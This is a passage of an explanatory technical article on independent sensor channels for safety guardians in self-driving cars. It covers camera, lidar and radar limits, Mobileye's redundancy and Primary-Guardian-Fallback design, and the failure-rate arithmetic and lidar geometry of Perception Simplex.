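# Independent sensor channels for the safety guardian of a self-driving car

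## What a driving guardian is and how it sees

A driving guardian is a second system in a self-driving car that checks the main driving system's plan and can veto it or apply the brakes. The main system, which engineers call the primary, plans a path from sensor data, then steers, accelerates and brakes to follow it. When the guardian rejects the primary's plan, the car switches to the fallback, a simpler plan that may be just to come to a full stop in the lane.

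In many recent designs the primary is an end-to-end policy, a neural network trained to turn sensor input, often camera images alone, into a planned path or steering and braking commands. Such a network has no written rule for telling a truck from the sky, which makes its safety hard to prove. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that published work supports its safety claims mostly with benchmark results and seldom with formal guarantees. It predicts that practical cars will need some mechanism that constrains or monitors the network on the road. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, already has a separate onboard layer that verifies the paths its learned driver produces, described in its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

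The general idea comes from control engineering, where it is called simplex. A high-performance controller that engineers cannot fully verify normally runs the system, and a simpler one that they can analyse takes over when safety requires it. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied this design to obstacle detection because they found the deadliest errors there. They tabulated four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system had not detected a large object in its path (a truck, a crash barrier, a white semi-trailer). In the fourth, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. The table records how the systems responded, which is not necessarily the legal or technical cause of each crash.

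An imagined case shows what a guardian is for. A car is travelling along a motorway at dusk at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), under a policy that uses only cameras. An overturned box truck lies across the lane, its pale roof facing the car against a pale sky. Nearly every truck in the policy's training data was upright, so the policy does not recognise this one and plans a path straight through the roof. If the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second squared, it needs 30² / (2 × 7), or about 64 metres, to stop, and it travels another 15 metres during a half-second delay before the brakes act. Some part of the car therefore has to detect the truck from about 80 metres away.

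Something similar happened in Taiwan in June 2020, when a white Tesla Model 3 drove into a white cargo truck lying on its side across the motorway. According to Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says*, the driver told emergency responders that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. The Drive's *Autopilot Blamed for Tesla's Crash Into Overturned Truck* gives a reported speed of 68 mph (about 30 metres per second) and describes smoke from the tyres about two seconds before impact. The crash came a year before Tesla began to give up radar, so it was not a failure of cameras alone.

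### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

A camera records brightness and colour over a fine grid of pixels. It can read a road sign or the colour of a traffic light better than any other sensor on the car, but it depends on the light that reaches it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) lists glare, low sun, condensation and raindrops on the lens, and the loss of contrast in fog as problems for cameras. Darkness is another.

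NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, handles glare and other conditions that reduce visibility. Its file, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect that conditions had impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In further crashes identified from Tesla's responses, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA has raised these as concerns but has not ruled on them, and its letter to Tesla dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), still refers to a "potential failure".

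Cameras also have difficulty with distance, because they don't measure it directly and software has to estimate it. With a pair of cameras, software estimates distance from disparity, the shift in an object's position between the two images. Distance Z equals fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the disparity. A small error in d therefore produces an error in Z that grows with Z². With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a gap of half a metre, a quarter-pixel error in disparity shifts the estimate by 0.4 metres at 40 metres and by 1.6 metres at 80 metres. Lidar error grows only in proportion to distance, which is one reason Bansal and colleagues chose lidar for their safety layer.

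A lidar sends out laser pulses and times the echoes (some models measure a shift in frequency instead). The truck's echo returns after about half a microsecond, and the sensor reports a point in space 80 metres ahead. Because lidar supplies its own light, dusk hardly affects it. Fog, rain and snow scatter and absorb the pulses, which reduces both the range and the number of points, and dirt or ice on the window has a similar effect. *AD²* (2026), a paper on attacks against driving systems, notes that dark and mirror-like surfaces return little light and that there are gaps between the scan layers. If neighbouring layers are 0.4 degrees apart, the gap at 80 metres is 56 centimetres. Four or five layers would hit a truck roof two and a half metres high, but a tyre lying flat on the road could fall between two layers.

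Radar uses radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and measures an object's range, angle and, from the frequency shift of the echo, the speed at which it approaches or recedes. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites studies in which fog and rain had negligible effects on radar and moderate to severe effects on lidar and cameras. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) rates cameras poor in both conditions, lidar medium in rain and poor in fog, and radar high in both. Press coverage often blurs this difference between radar and lidar. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes both as little affected by low visibility, which for lidar is fair in sun glare but wrong in fog. Radar also has a weather problem when water or dirt collects on its cover, but it is a smaller one.

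Radar's main weakness is that it measures angle poorly. A beam 4 degrees wide covers 5.6 metres at a distance of 80 metres, more than the width of a lane, so an echo may come from the lane or from something beside it. Radar can pick out moving objects by their speed, but a stationary truck closes at the speed of the car, as does every sign gantry, guardrail and metal plate in the road. If the software brakes for all such echoes, the car stops for bridges, but if it discards them, it also discards the truck. *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists weak sensitivity to static objects, false detections on metal and faint echoes from pedestrians among radar's drawbacks. Metal amplifies the signal, while wood is almost transparent to it.

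On a clear evening, the lidar has the best chance of detecting the overturned truck. In thick fog, its range may fall below the 80 metres the car needs, and radar is the only sensor whose signal still arrives intact.

### A view of its own

A guardian has an easier task than the primary because it doesn't need to know what an object is, where the object will go next or which exit to take. Bansal and colleagues argue formally that a car can avoid collisions knowing only which areas obstacles occupy, without separating or classifying the obstacles. The guardian can therefore treat the truck's roof as an obstacle without recognizing it as part of a truck.

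*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev et al., 2026) describes a guardian of this kind on an experimental car in Munich. The main system has a roof lidar, cameras, radar and satellite positioning. The guardian has a small embedded computer, one low-mounted lidar at the front and the authority to apply the service brake. It receives only the planned path from the main system. It uses that path to compute the strip of road the car's body will sweep, and it brakes for solid objects inside the strip. In the truck example, the policy's bad plan would help the guardian, because it marks out the strip where the truck's roof lies. The planned path is still a shared input, and if the car did not follow it, the guardian would monitor the wrong piece of road.

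By contrast, the guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) gets its description of the scene from the driving policy's own intermediate outputs. It sits between a finished policy and the controls and applies five safety rules, including one that escalates to braking ahead of a collision. It can catch a command that ignores a hazard in the policy's outputs, but it cannot catch the overturned truck, because the truck isn't in the scene description.

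These designs differ in whether the guardian forms a separate channel, meaning a chain from sensor to judgement that can report a hazard without help from the other chains. The Munich guardian does, but the rule-based guard does not, however many sensors feed the policy underneath. Having many sensors does not guarantee separate channels, because most cars with several kinds of sensor combine the data into one picture of the road before they decide anything, a step known as fusion. Weast (2020), writing at Intel in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, objects that fusion gives overlapping coverage without independence, because mud on the camera lens or a metal plate that confuses the radar spoils a picture that needs every sensor to work. This conclusion may be too strong for newer networks. Possenti and colleagues cite fusion designs that tolerate degraded inputs and the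 failure of a sensor, though they add that such designs mask the damage without identifying the faulty part.

Separate channels can still fail together if they have a common cause, which is a single condition or fault that affects them all. Examples for a camera and a lidar include fog, a computer that both channels run on, and a gap in the training data behind both. Two industry standards cover different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards from equipment that malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from equipment that works as designed but still falls short. The unrecognised truck belongs under ISO 21448, since the camera and computer both work correctly. Adding an identical camera with a copy of the same network would protect against a cracked lens but would not help the system recognise the truck. Bansal and colleagues point out that replication does not protect against a fault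 in an algorithm that all the replicas share.

### The arithmetic of misses and ghosts

A miss, or false negative, is a dangerous failure to see or react to a real hazard. Weast argues that a sensor's failure to register an object should count as a miss only if it could lead to a crash, which excludes an object far off the road. A ghost, or false positive, is a reaction to a hazard that is not there.

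What a guardian is worth depends on how often it misses at the moments when the policy has already failed:

rate of unprotected failures = rate of policy failures × P(guardian misses | policy has failed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the policy produces one plan per 10,000 hours of driving that would end in a crash, and the guardian misses 1 in 100 of those cases. The car then has one unprotected failure per million hours. If the guardian instead misses half of them, the car has one per 20,000 hours, which is only half the rate without a guardian. These numbers are illustrative, as is the fleet in the table, which drives 100,000 hours a day.

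| Guardian's misses, given a policy failure | Mean time between unprotected failures | In the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 hours | one every ten days |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 hours | one a day |
| 1 in 2 | 20,000 hours | five a day |
| all of them | 10,000 hours | ten a day |

For comparison, Weast estimates that human drivers have about one injury accident per 50,000 hours of driving. Not every unprotected failure would injure someone, but on these figures, whether the car has fewer injury accidents than human drivers depends on the guardian.

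A guardian that performs well in ordinary traffic can still miss half of the policy's failures. Suppose that the policy does not detect the hazard in half of its failures, and detects it but plans badly in the other half. A guardian that relies on the policy's own picture of the scene misses every failure of the first kind. Even if it misses only 1 in 100 of the second kind, its total miss rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 50.5 per cent. On ordinary traffic, the same guardian might miss 1 hazard in 100. An engineer can put this ordinary miss rate into the formula only if the guardian's and the policy's failures are independent, meaning that they coincide no more often than chance. The ratio of the miss rate during policy failures to the ordinary miss rate, here about 50, is the dependence factor c.

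The guardian can produce ghosts in every hour of driving, not only when the policy fails. Over a million hours, the policy in the example fails 100 times, and a good guardian catches 99 of those failures. If it also brakes for nothing once in 100 hours, it adds 10,000 false stops, about a hundred for each crash it prevents. Weast treats ghosts as a matter of comfort so long as other drivers keep a safe distance. One large regulatory case is consistent with this. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended the inquiry in July, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. But those cars had a human at the wheel who could overrule the brakes, which a robotaxi lacks.

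### Four positions

Designers disagree about which sensor data the guardian should use. Weast argues for two complete systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each able to drive the car by itself. The supplier Mobileye has adopted that design. Pan and colleagues build a small checker with its own lidar that does little except detect solid objects in the path and call for braking. The safety layer that Bansal and colleagues propose does a similar job by running an analysable algorithm on lidar data alongside the main driving software. Waymo first fuses camera, lidar and radar data. A separate layer then checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. Tesla uses only cameras, on Elon Musk's argument that people drive with eyes and brains, so any guardian in its cars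 has to work from the same images as the policy.

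## Two complete systems, one on cameras and one on radar and lidar

Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance chips and software to more than 50 carmakers, builds the two complete driving systems that Weast recommends, one on cameras and one on radar and lidar. Amnon Shashua, the chief executive, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, the chief technology officer, later added a rule for choosing between systems that disagree, in which one of the systems acts as the guardian.

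### How rare a failure has to be

In Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Shashua starts from the record of human drivers. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and have about 6 million accidents with injuries, or one for every 530,000 miles. At an assumed average speed of 10 miles per hour, that is a mean time between failures (MTBF) of about 50,000 hours. Shashua then imagines a fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, enough for a few dozen cities, each driving five hours a day, for a total of 500,000 hours a day.

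| Safety compared with human drivers | MTBF | Accidents in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 50,000 hours | ten a day |
| 10 times better | 500,000 hours | one a day |
| 100 times better | 5 million hours | one every ten days |
| 1,000 times better | 50 million hours | one every 100 days |

Shashua rounds the last two rows to one accident a week and one a quarter. He grants that making every car ten times safer would be a huge achievement for society. But an accident every day would be unbearable for the company that runs the fleet, financially and in the eyes of the public, so he sets the minimum at 1,000 times safer. This is a judgement about what a business can survive, and a regulator might accept a much smaller improvement.

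The assumed speed suits city traffic, but at 30 miles per hour, one accident per 530,000 miles would be one per 18,000 hours. The same fleet would cover three times the distance and so have three times as many accidents in every row.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, had already set a safety target based on deaths instead of injuries. They put the probability of a fatal accident at 10⁻⁶ per hour of human driving and proposed 10⁻⁹ for self-driving cars, inspired by the standards for air bags and aircraft.

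Test driving cannot establish such a rate. If a car has an accident with probability p in each hour, the probability that it completes 1/p hours of testing without one is (1 − p)^(1/p), which is about 37 per cent for small p. A car with an accident rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times too high, therefore has more than one chance in three of completing 100 million hours without an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that guaranteeing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take a billion hours of data, or roughly thirty billion miles. Testing would have to start again after every change to the planning software, because even one new line of code makes a different system.

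Their way round this is to separate mistakes in planning from mistakes in sensing. Recorded data can't test planning, because other drivers react to what the car does. For planning they wrote a set of formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The basic rule is that a car keeps a safe distance if it can still stop in time when the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. If the rear car does not accelerate during its response time, the gap it needs is

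gap = vρ + v²/2b − u²/2b

where v is its own speed, u is the speed of the car ahead, ρ is the response time and b is the hardest braking. With both cars at 30 metres per second, a half-second response and braking of 7 metres per second squared, the gap is 15 metres. For an overturned truck, u is zero and the gap is 79 metres, which is the stopping distance in the earlier example.

Because RSS assumes the worst that other drivers could reasonably do, the car doesn't have to predict what they will do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows the rules never causes an accident for which it is to blame under the model. But the proof assumes that the car has located the truck. If the car hasn't detected the truck, it doesn't compute a gap to it, so the remaining danger lies in sensing.

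### True Redundancy

Engineers can test for sensing mistakes with recorded data, because what the sensors detect depends much less on how the car drives. A billion hours of recordings would still be hard to collect. According to the 2017 paper, about 10⁵ hours are enough if the car has redundant subsystems. When two subsystems fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply. If each fails about once in 32,000 hours, or 10⁻⁴·⁵ per hour, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can check each subsystem with 100,000 hours of recordings, in which they should find about three failures.

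Mobileye's *True Redundancy* similarly compares tens of thousands of hours of testing for each separate channel with hundreds of millions for a fused system after every software update. The smaller test measures how often each subsystem fails, but not how often they fail together. Measuring that would take something like the original billion hours, so the whole reduction in testing depends on the assumption that the failures are independent.

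Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel that each detect every element of the driving environment and build their own model of the world. The software checks each model against RSS separately before the car combines the channels. To develop each channel without help from the other, Mobileye ran two fleets of development cars, one without radar or lidar and one without cameras. In the production car, the cameras are the main system and the radar and lidar are the safety back-up. Shashua compares the arrangement to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment.

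Mobileye objects to fusion for the same reason as Weast, which is that the sensors complement one another in a single model that relies on all of them. Shashua adds that a car with two systems can carry on safely when one of them fails, while a car with fused sensors has to stop driving immediately. That claim is too sweeping, since the survey by Possenti and colleagues cites fusion designs that tolerate the loss of a sensor. Shashua's stronger point is that nobody can test the parts of a fused model separately and then multiply the results.

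Shashua concedes that the split makes the engineering harder, because the camera-only car has to work out every distance from cues such as perspective, shading and motion. To show that his engineers had managed it, he published an unedited 40-minute drive through Jerusalem in a car with twelve cameras, two of Mobileye's own chips and no radar or lidar. The only interruption was to change the battery of the drone filming it. The film shows that the camera system could handle aggressive traffic, but 40 minutes is far too short to estimate a failure rate measured in thousands of hours.

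The camera channel also has some internal redundancy. Mobileye detects vehicles in two ways, by recognising their appearance in a single image and by triangulating their position from several cameras. The company counts only mistakes that inevitably lead to a crash as perception errors.

In its slides for the CES trade show in January 2025, Mobileye put the MTBF of the camera system then on sale at about 5 to 10 hours. It expected 500 to 1,000 hours from the next generation, which has ten times the computing power. If the radar-lidar system did equally well and failed independently, multiplying the two MTBFs would give the pair between 250,000 and 1 million hours, which is 5 to 20 times Shashua's figure for human drivers. To reach his minimum of 50 million hours, each system would need an MTBF of about 7,000 hours.

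This calculation treats two failures in the same hour as simultaneous. Independent failures that last a few seconds would overlap much less often, so the estimate is pessimistic in that respect, but it optimistically assumes that the failures are independent and that Mobileye's forecast is correct.

### Primary, guardian and fallback

Two systems can disagree, and the car then needs a rule. If it brakes whenever either system reports a hazard, a miss requires both to fail, but each can produce ghosts, so ghosts roughly double. With three sensors under the same rule they triple. Majority voting among three sensors, which engineers call two-out-of-three, reduces both kinds of error. If each sensor is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

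3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

For ε = 1/1,000, this is about three in a million. The error is O(ε²), meaning that for small ε it shrinks in proportion to the square of ε.

Voting works for a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake, but much of driving can't be reduced to yes or no. Three systems that each estimate the lane's position will produce three slightly different curves, so no two will match to form a majority. Averaging them can be worse than picking one at random. Where a motorway forks, for example, the average of a good path to the left and a good path to the right leads into the barrier between them.

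In their 2024 presentation *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz solve this by giving the three systems different jobs. The primary and the fallback each predict where the lane is. The guardian only has to judge whether the primary's prediction is valid, a yes-or-no question, instead of choosing among countless possible lanes. The car uses the primary's prediction if the guardian judges it valid, and the fallback's if not. They call this Primary-Guardian-Fallback (PGF) fusion.

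Their theorem is that PGF has the same property as a majority vote, and it takes only four cases to check:

| Primary | Guardian | The car uses | The result is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right, accepts | the primary's answer | never |
| right | wrong, rejects | the fallback's answer | if the fallback is wrong too |
| wrong | right, rejects | the fallback's answer | if the fallback is wrong too |
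| wrong | wrong, accepts | the primary's answer | always |

The result is wrong exactly when at least two systems fail. If the systems fail independently, each with probability ε, the probability of a wrong result is therefore 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for the vote.

For a braking decision, PGF gives the same result as the vote. In Mobileye's example, the camera is the primary, the radar is the guardian and the lidar is the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows them, and if they differ, it follows the lidar. In the case of the overturned truck, the camera detects no obstacle, the radar and lidar both detect one, and the car brakes. But if the radar's software discards the truck as one more stationary echo, the camera and radar agree that the road is clear, and the car drives on although its lidar has detected the truck.

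The theorem's result depends almost entirely on the condition of independence. A guardian that approves every plan is wrong only when the primary is wrong, so it has the same error rate as the primary, ε. But it never stops a bad plan, so the combined error rate stays at ε instead of falling to about 3ε². Real guardians lie somewhere between this one and a fully independent one. If each pair of systems has a dependence factor of c, the combined error rate can be as high as 3cε². With ε = 1/1,000 and c = 50, that is one error in about 6,700 decisions, compared with one in about 330,000 if the systems were independent.

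### Why not train one network on everything

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz object to feeding all the sensors into one large network that learns how much to rely on each. Engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that each reduce the error on a few examples. They argue that if one sensor is easier to learn from than another, the network quickly learns to use the easier one and makes slow progress with the harder one.

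They support this with a synthetic example in which every quantity is either +1 or −1. The truth y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, which could stand for "obstacle" and "clear road". Each sensor has its own error term, r₁, r₂ or r₃, which equals −1 with probability ε and +1 otherwise, independently of the others. The radar and lidar readings are simple:

x₁ = y·r₁ and x₂ = y·r₂

The camera supplies three numbers. Two of them, x₄ and x₅, are coin flips that have nothing to do with the road, and the third is

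x₃ = y·r₃·x₄·x₅

Multiplying the three numbers cancels the coin flips, because x₄² and x₅² are both 1, and leaves y·r₃. The camera's answer is therefore exactly as reliable as the radar's or the lidar's, but it appears only in the product of all three numbers. Any one or two of them alone are pure noise.

According to the theorem, if engineers train a small network for each sensor separately and then take a majority vote, they easily reach an error of O(ε²). If they instead train one network on all five numbers with SGD, its error stays at ε for a time of about T/ε, where T is the time it would take to learn the camera task alone.

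In rough outline, the joint network soon learns to use the radar and lidar. When these agree, it is wrong only if both are wrong, which has probability ε². When they disagree, which has probability 2ε(1 − ε), it can only guess, and it guesses wrong half the time. Its total error is ε² + ε(1 − ε) = ε, no better than one sensor. The camera could break the ties, but with ε = 1/1,000 only about two examples in a thousand contain a tie. The network therefore has few examples from which to learn to use the camera, and learning slows by a factor on the order of a thousand.

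This proves that joint training can waste a good sensor even when the sensors fail independently and there is an excellent way to combine them. Experiments would have to show whether large driving networks behave like this, and the effect may be less severe in them. In the example, the camera's answer is hidden in a product of three numbers, a kind of pattern that is especially hard to learn with gradient methods, whereas real images are full of partial clues such as edges and shadows.

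The delay also depends on how the network is trained. If engineers blank out the radar and lidar in a tenth of the training examples, the network has only the camera to learn from in those cases, and by the same reasoning the delay drops from about 1,000T to about 10T. They could also train the camera part alone first and connect the other sensors later. This example assumes that the three sensors are independent, so it isn't evidence that real sensors fail independently.

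Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz have a second objection to end-to-end policies, which applies whatever the sensors. A network trained to predict what a human driver would do next learns common behaviour rather than correct behaviour. Most drivers roll through stop signs, so the network learns to do the same. Mobileye's design uses RSS to distinguish correct from incorrect driving. The company still includes an end-to-end network in its cars. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz consider that acceptable because the network is one of several redundant components, and its own MTBF can be low.

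### Which sensors feed which role

The fullest statement of the safety case is a 17-page paper from November 2024, written by Shalev-Shwartz, Moran Molnar, Ilai Granot, Almog Shany and Shashua, according to aeemobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) introduces the paper with two requirements. A self-driving system must have a mean time between failures (MTBF) at least as good as that of human drivers. It must also eliminate unreasonable risk, and the provider must be open about where reasonable risk ends.

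The first requirement is far weaker than the factor of 1,000 that Shashua had said in 2020 was necessary for robotaxi fleets. The second makes up for some of the difference because it rules out certain failures however rare they are. In Mobileye's CES slides, a car that cannot react to a baby lying on the road is unreasonably dangerous, even though almost no driver ever encounters one, while two flat tyres at the same moment are a reasonable risk.

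The same slides sort errors into four kinds and give a remedy for each:

- RSS handles planning errors, such as a misjudgement of what another driver intends.
- Built-in spares and a safe stop on the shoulder handle hardware failures and software bugs that the car can identify.
- For errors that engineers can reproduce on a test track, Mobileye draws the boundary between reasonable and unreasonable risk and eliminates what falls on the wrong side.
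- PGF handles "black swans", rare failures that nobody can easily predict or reproduce.

Mobileye does not assign PGF's three roles to three sensors once and for all. The assignment changes with the decision:

| Decision | Primary | Guardian | Fallback | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical objects | a network that fuses the results of all subsystems | an RSS check on each sensor separately, with a two-out-of-three vote | minimal braking if two of three sensors show an RSS violation, otherwise the end-to-end network | cameras, radar, lidar |
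| Lane position | RoadX, a network that fuses camera images with a map | a "lane validator" network | a lane path from an end-to-end network | cameras, map |
| Traffic lights | a system that works in separate steps | a "stop or go" network | an end-to-end network | cameras, map |

For physical objects, the guardian has the independent channels that True Redundancy promises. If the fused network overlooks the overturned truck, the radar and the lidar can each show that the car is closer to it than the RSS distance, and two votes are enough to make the car brake. The primary in this row fuses all the sensors, so Mobileye accepts fusion as long as the result is checked.

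In the other two rows, by contrast, the primary, guardian and fallback all use the cameras and the map, so if low sun washes out the lane markings, all three are affected. The RoadX network generates a lane while the validator network only judges one, and this difference may protect against a quirk in one network, but it doesn't protect against a bad image.

Cameras are almost the only option for traffic lights, because neither radar nor lidar can detect which colour is lit. But relying on cameras alone is hard to reconcile with Mobileye's statement that both channels sense every element of the environment. In Mobileye's diagram, the guardian checks for red lights using the same camera images as the system it supervises.

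### Where it stands in late 2026

Mobileye sells the design in stages. SuperVision, its hands-free system for drivers who keep watching the road, is based on the camera channel and was on more than 300,000 cars in China by early 2025, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. At that time, a version on newer chips was due to reach Porsche, Audi and Volkswagen models in 2026. Chauffeur, which lets the driver look away on motorways at up to 130 km/h, adds imaging radar and lidar and was due to launch with Audi in 2027. Drive is for driverless vehicles.

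The radar-lidar channel depends heavily on its imaging radar, because a channel that drives alone must not filter out stationary trucks. The report *Mobileye*, from aeemobility, describes a sensor that produces half a million detections a second, with enough vertical resolution to pick out a vehicle standing under a bridge. In Mobileye's platforms, the radar also replaces short-range lidar.

The company's CES slides include results from a carmaker's tests, which required a detection range of 130 metres for each object. The radar detected a dummy lying on open road at 181 to 214 metres, and at 136 to 143 metres when the dummy lay near a guard rail. These distances are all well beyond the 80 metres the car needs for the truck, though Mobileye chose which results to show. The slides put the start of production in 2025, while Mobileye's *CES 2025* (2025), a summary of the same talk, puts it in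 2026.

Mobileye's plans for the lidar have been less steady. It had planned to release its own lidar, a type that measures a shift in frequency, in 2025. In 2024 it announced that it was ending development, and it later chose Innoviz, another Israeli company, to supply the lidar for Drive.

Driverless service is also behind the original schedule. When Mobileye first showed a car that combined both subsystems, it planned to open robotaxi services in Germany and Israel later that year. *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company now plans to run its own service in one American city, competing with some of the carmakers it supplies. MOIA, Volkswagen's ride-hailing company, already uses Mobileye's technology, according to InsideEVs' *Mobileye, Supplier Of Robotaxi Tech, Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Fleet*.

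Mobileye (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD, a German certification body, formally recommended its safety management system in March for cars that drive themselves without human supervision under set conditions. The recommendation endorses how the company manages safety but does not measure how often its cars fail. In the United States, UA.News' *Uber announced the launch of driverless robotaxis in 2027*, which relays a Bloomberg report from late 2026, names only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox as running robotaxis with no operator in the cabin. By that account, no driverless fleet in the United States has yet tested Mobileye's failure estimates.

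## A small checker with its own lidar or radar

Mobileye's radar-lidar system must be able to drive the car by itself. A guardian can be far smaller if it only has to detect solid objects in the planned path. Simple geometry on lidar data is enough for that, and engineers can work out beforehand which objects a geometric method will detect and at what distance. According to Bansal and colleagues, nobody has yet done this for perception systems built on deep learning.

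### Lidar geometry in Perception Simplex

Bansal and colleagues started designing Perception Simplex, their lidar safety layer, by reducing what its obstacle detector must report. The detector needs an object's height only to tell whether the car can pass underneath. It may place an object too near, which makes the ride somewhat less comfortable, but any error that places it too far away must stay within a fixed bound. For each object, the detector then has to report only a distance and a line on the road that the car must not cross.

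The detector uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so in each direction it returns a column of points. The software works up the column from the lowest point, which it assumes is on the road, and computes the slope between each point and the next:

α = arctan(Δz / Δx)

Here Δz is the difference in height and Δx is the difference in horizontal distance. The slope is zero on a flat road and 90 degrees on the side of a truck. Where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the software marks that point and everything above it in the column as an obstacle. It then groups neighbouring obstacle points into objects.

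The software is certain to detect any upright object tall enough for two lasers to hit, whatever it looks like. Suppose two lasers hit the same upright surface. The slope from the road to the lower point is some angle α, and the slope between the two points is 90 degrees. The slope changes by α and then by 90 − α. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more, far above the threshold. In the example of the overturned truck, the lasers are 56 centimetres apart at 80 metres, so at least two will hit any upright surface taller than about 1.1 metres.

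The software may miss an object that only one laser hits. Suppose the lidar is 2 metres above the road and one laser hits an object 80 metres away. If it hits at a height of 50 centimetres, the laser below it hits the road about 2.3 metres in front of the object. The slope between the two points is 12 degrees, so the software detects the object. If it hits at 28 centimetres, the laser below hits the road almost 10 metres in front. The slope is then less than 2 degrees, so the software classifies the object as road.

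Bansal and colleagues extend the calculation to sloping surfaces, objects with a gap underneath, changes in the road's gradient and sensor noise. For the 64-laser lidar used in a public dataset from Waymo, the minimum height that guarantees detection stays below half a metre out to the sensor's range of 75 metres. The guarantee has three conditions:

- Every pulse that hits something solid must return a strong enough echo. Smoke, fog and rain can break this condition, as can extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
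- The object must be wide enough to catch a point, which at 75 metres means about 17 centimetres.
- At least one laser must hit the road in front of the object. The roof lidar in the Waymo data therefore cannot cover the nearest 6.7 metres, and the car needs extra lidars mounted lower down.

Their rule of thumb for bad weather is that the range shrinks tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog, which would reduce 75 metres to 75 centimetres. The rule is probably too pessimistic, because it counts only the light lost in the air and ignores that echoes weaken with distance even on a clear day.

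### When the safety layer brakes

If the safety layer detects an obstacle that the main software has missed, it calculates whether the obstacle could get into the car's path before the car could stop, and brakes if so. It does nothing about obstacles that the main software has already detected.

The layer therefore protects against missed objects but not against bad plans. In Bansal and colleagues' example, a deer jumps into the road. If the main software misses the deer, the safety layer brakes. Once the main software detects the deer, the layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the animal, because the layer cannot judge whether avoiding it would cause a worse crash. The Munich guardian brakes for anything solid in the planned strip, whether or not the main system has detected it, so it is easier to combine with an end-to-end policy, which may not produce a list of objects to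 compare against.

The guaranteed detection distance sets a speed limit. If the software is certain to detect an object at distance D, the car brakes at a, and the delay before braking is L, the car can always stop for a stationary object if its speed is below

v = √(a²L² + 2aD) − aL

If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a half-second delay, as in the truck example, a distance of 75 metres limits its speed to about 29 metres per second, just below its motorway speed of 30.

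Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. These contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, counted frame by frame. An automatic check found adequate detections for 7,402 of them, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to labels that did not fit the real object and 10 to a single vehicle that the software had split into two pieces, so by their count the detector missed no obstacles.

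This is a good result, but the system's designers made those 163 judgements themselves. Even 7,565 independent successes could rule out only miss rates above about 1 in 2,500, and these were not independent, since the same vehicles recur from frame to frame. The test also measures the ordinary miss rate, not the rate on objects that a driving policy had missed.

For the braking logic, they ran 2,400 simulated approaches to a vehicle in the car's lane, at speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second and distances from 10 to 100 metres. The simulated lidar was coarser, with half as many lasers spread over twice the angle, so the speed limit was only 17.7 metres per second (64 km/h). In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the main software's output. Below the limit, these runs ended exactly as they did when the car braked fully from the start, so the only collisions were ones that braking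 could not have prevented. Above the limit, the guarded car collided more often than the one that braked immediately. The limit is calculated with a computing delay of only a hundredth of a second. A half-second delay would reduce it to about 14 metres per second (52 km/h).

### Needless stops and borrowed lane lines

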